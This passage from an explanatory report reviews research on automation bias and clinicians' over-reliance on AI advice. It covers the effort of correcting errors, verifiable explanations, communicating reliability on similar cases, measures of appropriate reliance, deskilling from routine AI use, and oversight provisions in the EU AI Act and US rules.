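Money cannot fully explain why participants checked, because many did so in the first three experiments, where they received a flat fee regardless of mistakes. Mazes are also an unusually favorable test of explanations, because a wrong path always crossed a wall, which anyone could see. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to high-stakes decisions, or to highlights that show only part of a model's reasoning. They did not test clinicians or data scientists.

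If the rule does apply in medicine, a busy doctor may check less than the patient would want, because the doctor spends the time checking but the patient is the one most harmed by a mistake. Under the rule, checking also becomes less worthwhile as models improve. With an AI that was right 99% of the time, a participant in the 50-cent version should have spent no more than a second and a half checking.

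### When correcting takes more work than accepting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes more effort. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers reviewed greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half could reject a wrong figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

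People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but did not differ after adjustment for who took part and how long they spent. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not they should have. The summary in the safety report leaves out the drop in correct figures rejected. The AI was wrong on four of the seven figures that counted. In normal use, with far fewer errors, the reluctance would probably have helped more than it hurt.

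A bonus for accuracy had no effect. This need not contradict the maze results, because the bonus was small. It paid 75 pence to the top 10% of participants, so for an average participant it was worth less than a penny per table.

Participants also lacked the knowledge to spot some errors. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required knowing the reporting rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, although only 1,230 participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

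Medical software can create the same imbalance if doctors must write a reason for rejecting its advice but not for accepting it. Doctors may respond differently from crowdworkers, who have more to gain from saving effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified seven studies in which experts did tasks resembling their own work. Three found only weak evidence of automation bias, and the other four found none. But seven is a small number, and the earache and mammography experiments found large effects among doctors doing familiar tasks.

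### Explanations that let users verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with an individual decision only if it lets the user verify the answer. They compare good explanations to the solutions of certain hard problems in computer science, which can take very long to find but are quick to check. A path through a maze can be checked this way, as can a birthplace for Einstein when the explanation quotes a trusted encyclopedia. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't let the user verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

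A small change in the question can make an explanation of little use. Suppose a maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest. Drawing the path to the AI's choice doesn't help much, because the user can't tell whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in all five. This happened in three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern may look clearer than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already published. They also count the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues as a failure, although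 nobody knew the right treatment for those patients.

Still, the argument accounts for much of what happened to clinicians. Feature lists and heatmaps can sometimes help users spot a bad model, but users can't confirm from them that a drug or a diagnosis is right. A user who sees that an explanation is bad still has to solve the case from the beginning, so the explanation has saved no time. Under this argument, explanations can also be useful without being faithful to the model, because a doctor who can confirm a diagnosis from the evidence doesn't immediately need to know how the software reached it.

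In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters had search results, to which the AI could add a list of evidence, an explanation or its own verdict. With only the evidence added, raters were right 79.3% of the time on claims that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without the AI's help. The evidence made no significant difference on claims that the AI had misjudged. This doesn't necessarily mean that raters resisted bad information, because the AI's evidence may have been sound even where its verdict was wrong. The types of help that were more useful when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong.

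Law and colleagues ran a similar test with data analysts. Participants who saw a chatbot's code and output could check some of its claims just by comparing numbers, and they were much better at recognising wrong claims. Clinicians can rarely make such a simple comparison in their tasks.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasions it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when users follow whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. By that standard, many participants in experiments with planted errors behaved sensibly, because they had reason to expect an accurate system. But users can meet the standard only if they know how reliable the AI is.

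### Telling users how reliable the model is

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main approaches to over-reliance: getting users to weigh the evidence themselves and helping them understand how reliable the system is. The rule for checking suggests why displaying the system's overall accuracy, the obvious way to convey reliability, might not be enough.

Take an invented model that has diagnosed 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 had an unusual combination of symptoms. Suppose that a mistake is as costly as 30 minutes of a doctor's time and that checking takes five minutes:

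| Past patients | Model right | Expected cost of not checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes | No |
| 900 typical | 95% | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes | No |
| 100 unusual | 45% | 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 minutes | Yes |

A doctor who knows only the model's overall accuracy would never check its diagnoses, and would accept a wrong one for more than half of the unusual patients. If the doctor knew how accurate the model was on similar patients, they would check only the diagnoses that are likely to be wrong.

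*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Describing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved participants' decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not. One plausible reason is that when a model gets a case wrong, its confidence score may be wrong too, while its past results don't depend on that score. Participants did not report understanding the system better, even though their decisions improved. The paper bases recommendations for clinical software on these findings, but the experiment did not test such software in use.

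*Engaging with AI* tested a chart comparing the user's past performance with the AI's. With the chart, reliance got slightly worse, though not significantly, and people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

A hospital would also have to decide which cases count as similar. Grouping cases by age could have exposed the age-biased pneumonia model from Michigan, but grouping them by symptoms might not have. There may be few close matches. If a model was right for six of the ten most similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be from about 26% to 88%. For decisions such as which antidepressant to prescribe, there may be no agreed right answers to calculate a record from.

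Clinicians have tested two designs that change from case to case. Jabbour and colleagues hid predictions that were mostly wrong, with mixed results. The Lahore traffic-light trial showed physicians ChatGPT's overall accuracy and a coloured signal for each recommendation, which improved their scores. If physicians respond as Gurney's participants did, most of that gain came from the coloured signals.

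## How explanations should be tested with users

Developers often test an explanation by asking users how much they trust or like it, or by checking whether users can predict what the model will do. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared both methods with the decisions people made and found that neither reliably predicted those decisions.

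In two experiments, crowdworkers looked at 24 photographs of meals while a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI explained its answers by either showing four meals it classed as similar or listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% preferred the AI that showed example meals. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients.

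| | Example meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making the decision (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who relied on the ratings in the second experiment would have chosen the ingredient list, although people caught fewer errors with it. Overall accuracy would barely have shown the problem either, because the AI was right three times in four. The table's figures work out to about 74% correct with example meals and 73% with ingredients. Each person saw only three wrong answers with each explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

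They also had 11 people think aloud while doing the second task. Eight preferred the example meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through their reasoning may have made them study the explanations more closely than they otherwise would. Sivaraman's intensive care doctors also thought aloud. This is a good way to learn why clinicians reject advice, but it may make them seem to read explanations more carefully than they do at work.

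### When ratings and behaviour come apart

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied 59 nurses and nine physicians. For each of 21 short cases, participants accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and rated their trust in it. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants rated their trust in these 0.77 points lower (after adjustment) than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted them 374 of 748 times (50%).

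Participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations, so they did treat good advice differently from bad. But nobody could have predicted from a difference of 0.77 points that they would accept half of the wrong recommendations. The conditions should also have made them suspicious, because the AI was wrong more often than right and they learned after each case whether it had been right.

Participants never gave their own diagnosis first, so the 50% is not a rate of over-reliance. The researchers also counted 50 decisions as rejections because participants did not make them within a time limit. Without those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and 87% of the right ones. An online survey company supplied the participants, and nobody checked their professional credentials.

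*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire is worth including in a user test, but it cannot replace counting how often people follow the advice.

### Explanations with no content

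People may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a prototype that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into groups that saw no explanation, a real one, or a placebo that looked like an explanation but gave no reasons for the recommendation. People who saw the placebo reported about as much trust in the system as those who saw a real explanation. The study was too small to show that the two were equally effective, and it measured how much people said they trusted the system.

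A test that only compares users who see explanations with users who don't cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something to read. Adding a group that sees placebo explanations makes this possible. The antidepressant experiment included such a group, but hardly any of the other clinical studies did.

A random pattern can serve as the placebo for highlighted text or a heatmap. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's answer with random highlighting followed it more often, and did better, than people who saw the answer alone. Real highlighting worked better still. Without the random highlighting for comparison, the whole improvement from real highlighting would have looked like a benefit of explaining the AI's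 reasons.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Testing whether an explanation exposes a faulty model requires a model with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by adding a misleading clue to one category of training images. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, and a model trained to estimate bone age learned to use the tag. Other models learned to use a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed each fault by adding the clue to new images. They called a model faulty if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the clue's category, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

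They then checked whether explanations of the faulty models looked different from explanations of normal ones. When the researchers knew which clue to look for and used images that contained it, several methods could reveal a tag or stripes, but they were worse at revealing blur. On images without the clue, the methods could not reliably distinguish faulty models from normal ones. Some saliency maps also highlighted the clue when a normal model was not using it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model.

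Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading clues. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the fault without a warning. The only kind that helped those who were warned measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, and it helped only when the clues were easy to see.

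Warning participants about a fault changes what the test measures. If developers tell them what the fault might be, the test measures whether an explanation can confirm a suspicion. People in a hospital or a data science team usually have no such suspicion. The data scientists in Kaur's census study had no warning either, and they missed most of the planted faults. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods in a different way and is more hopeful, concluding that some may reveal unknown clues. But even if an explanation contains a sign of the fault, users still have to notice it.

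### Two rates instead of one

Even when researchers record people's answers before and after advice, agreement with the AI is a poor measure of reliance because people often agree with it by coincidence. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical experiments with 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between experiments.

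Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches from wrong to right ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the user was right and the AI wrong

The over-reliance rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The invented user was initially wrong on 24 cases where the AI was right, and right on 14 where it was wrong. This user switched to the AI's answer on 18 of the 24 and 10 of the 14, which gives a relative AI reliance of 18 ÷ 24 = 75% and a relative self-reliance of 4 ÷ 14 = 29%. The more stubborn user switched on 9 of the 24 and 1 of the 14, which gives rates of 38% and 93%.

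Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To beat the AI, the user must keep more right answers against bad advice than the number of good answers lost by rejecting good advice:

relative self-reliance × 14 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 24

For the first user this is 4 against 6, and for the second 13 against 15. Both are two short, so both scored 78, whereas the AI alone would have scored 80. The formula doesn't account for how well the user would do alone, so an expert who is better than the AI could satisfy it and still do worse with advice than without.

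Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on half of the 16 reviews. Some participants also saw which words had influenced its answer.

| | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 30% | 28% |
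| AI's answer with highlighted words | 39% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that highlighting reduced under-reliance without significantly increasing over-reliance. They also take the 72% self-reliance of the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflects a reluctance to switch, because that group switched almost as often to wrong answers as to right ones. Highlighting may have helped people be more selective, though the increase from 30% to 39% was only just statistically significant. The task was also so hard that participants working alone scored about 55%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

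Combining the two rates into a single score brings back the original problem, because when an AI is usually right, a design that makes people agree with it more often will improve the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations, compared with 40.0% without them, and the analysis found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

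Measuring both rates requires asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice, which may make them less willing to change their minds. If the finished software will show its advice immediately, a test should include a group that sees it immediately. Researchers can then use the answers of people working without AI to estimate how that group would have done alone.

### How often people and AI beat either alone

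Schemmer's standard is hard to meet. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference to these results.

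People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. That comparison matters more to a hospital that does not intend to let software make diagnoses alone. Comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone shows how much good advice the doctors fail to use. A study therefore needs to report scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with AI, but many of the mammography and language-model trials reported only two of the three.

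### Trusting too much or choosing badly

When users perform worse than the AI, that result does not show why. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate the difficulty of knowing how often the AI is right from that of deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. Under that definition, a wrong choice also counts the same whether the AI and the user were about equally likely to be right or one was far more likely. The alternative they propose uses decision theory to work out how well someone could do using only the information available at the time.

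In the invented example, the user and the AI are both right on 56 cases and one of them is right on 38 others. Suppose that those 38 disagreements are of two kinds, which the user can tell apart:

| Disagreements | AI right | User right |
|---|---|---|
| 18 typical cases | 16 | 2 |
| 20 unusual cases | 8 | 12 |

The best policy is to follow the AI on typical cases and ignore it on unusual ones, which gives 56 + 16 + 12 = 84 right answers. Users can't be expected to reach the 94 that perfect reliance would give, because nothing distinguishes the two typical cases where the AI is wrong. Always following the AI gives 80, so combining its advice with the user's judgement can add at most four right answers.

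The first user accepted the AI's answer in 28 disagreements, ten more than the best policy would. Guo and colleagues call this over-reliance, which they define by how often someone follows the AI overall. Accepting 28 answers and choosing them as well as possible would mean accepting all 18 on typical cases and ten on unusual ones:

56 + 16 + 4 + 6 = 82

The user scored 78. The gap of six between 78 and 84 then splits into two losses:

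- The reliance loss, from accepting too many answers, is 84 − 82 = 2.
- The discrimination loss, from accepting the wrong ones, is 82 − 78 = 4.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain, which is four here, so they can compare different tasks. A general warning about the AI's mistakes could at best recover the two points of reliance loss. Recovering the rest would require helping this user tell typical cases from unusual ones.

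In a reanalysis of the law-school questions from Bansal's experiment, people accepted the AI's answer slightly too often, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from accepting the answer on the wrong questions. The paper suggests that explanations should help users see when the AI is likely to be right instead of describing how it reached its answer. This fits Gurney's finding that records of performance on similar cases improved decisions.

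The method can also show that an experiment could not have succeeded. In the hotel-review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would barely have improved on the AI's performance.

It is difficult to estimate what an ideal user could have known. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues picked the best choice in hindsight for each combination of case and answers. If nearly every combination is unique, this gives the ideal user knowledge that no real person could have, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together.

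### Why one session can mislead

Most experiments last an hour or less, whereas a doctor may use the same software for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of decisions made with algorithms, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with use or persisted after the algorithm was removed.

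Wang and Baiocchi separate three effects, each of which compares groups of people at the same point in time:

- **Immediate effect:** people using the AI for the first time, minus people who have never had it.
- **Habituation effect:** people who have used the AI throughout, minus people using it for the first time.
- **Skilling effect:** people who have just lost the AI after long use, minus people who have never had it.

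Suppose that doctors who have never used the AI are right 70% of the time, first-time users 78%, and long-term users 74%, falling to 66% when the AI is taken away. The immediate effect is 8 points and the habituation effect is −4, so the AI still improves accuracy by 4 points after long use. The skilling effect is also −4, which would affect patients whenever the AI was unavailable. A single-session test would measure only the 8-point gain.

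Many trials switch the AI on and off at random from one case to the next, which biases the results if people's habits carry over between cases. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and constant use makes people 20 points more likely to agree with it. In a long trial with the AI on for half of the cases, people would develop only half of that habit, or 10 points. The missing 10 points of agreement would have raised accuracy by 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 8 points, so the trial would understate the software's benefit by that amount. More deference helps here because the AI is usually right and the example assumes that people become equally more likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong. If the habit made them miss the few errors that matter most, average accuracy would not show it.

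Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest gain or lose it at different times. This lets researchers estimate all three effects, but it needs many participants. In simulations where people deferred to the AI more over time, the design needed about 175 participants to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than switching the AI on and off from case to case if habits had a strong effect, and about 3,700 if the effect was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. The method also assumes that the AI stays the same and that colleagues do not influence one another. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long in a hospital.

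Trust can change within a session. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, it fell over the 21 cases in one set but not in the other. The sets differed in their cases, the placement of some errors and their time rules, so the researchers could not tell why trust fell in only one.

### Losing skill after routine use

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. It compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall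 of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the AI caused that fall, experienced doctors became noticeably worse at an important task within months. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, as may the doctors' workload. Measuring Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect would instead mean comparing doctors who had just lost the AI with similar doctors who had never used it, during the same months. The study also cannot show whether such a loss would keep growing, or how quickly doctors would recover with practice.

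Anyone testing an explanation should therefore measure users' unaided performance again after they have used the software for a while. An explanation that teaches doctors what to look for might protect their skills, while one that only points to the answer might not, and a single session would not show the difference.

### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

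Awareness may not change much, since planted errors misled even the Lahore physicians who had trained in judging a language model's output.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

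In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, describes the kind of information clinicians would need to review the basis for a recommendation, but it is not legally binding.

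Neither Article 14 nor the American guidance requires developers to give users wrong advice and count how often they accept it. The American approach depends heavily on clinicians' ability to judge a recommendation from the reasons given, but in most of the experiments with planted errors, showing clinicians the reasons did little to help them reject bad advice. A hospital that wants to know how its own staff would respond will have to ask the developer for such a test or run one itself.
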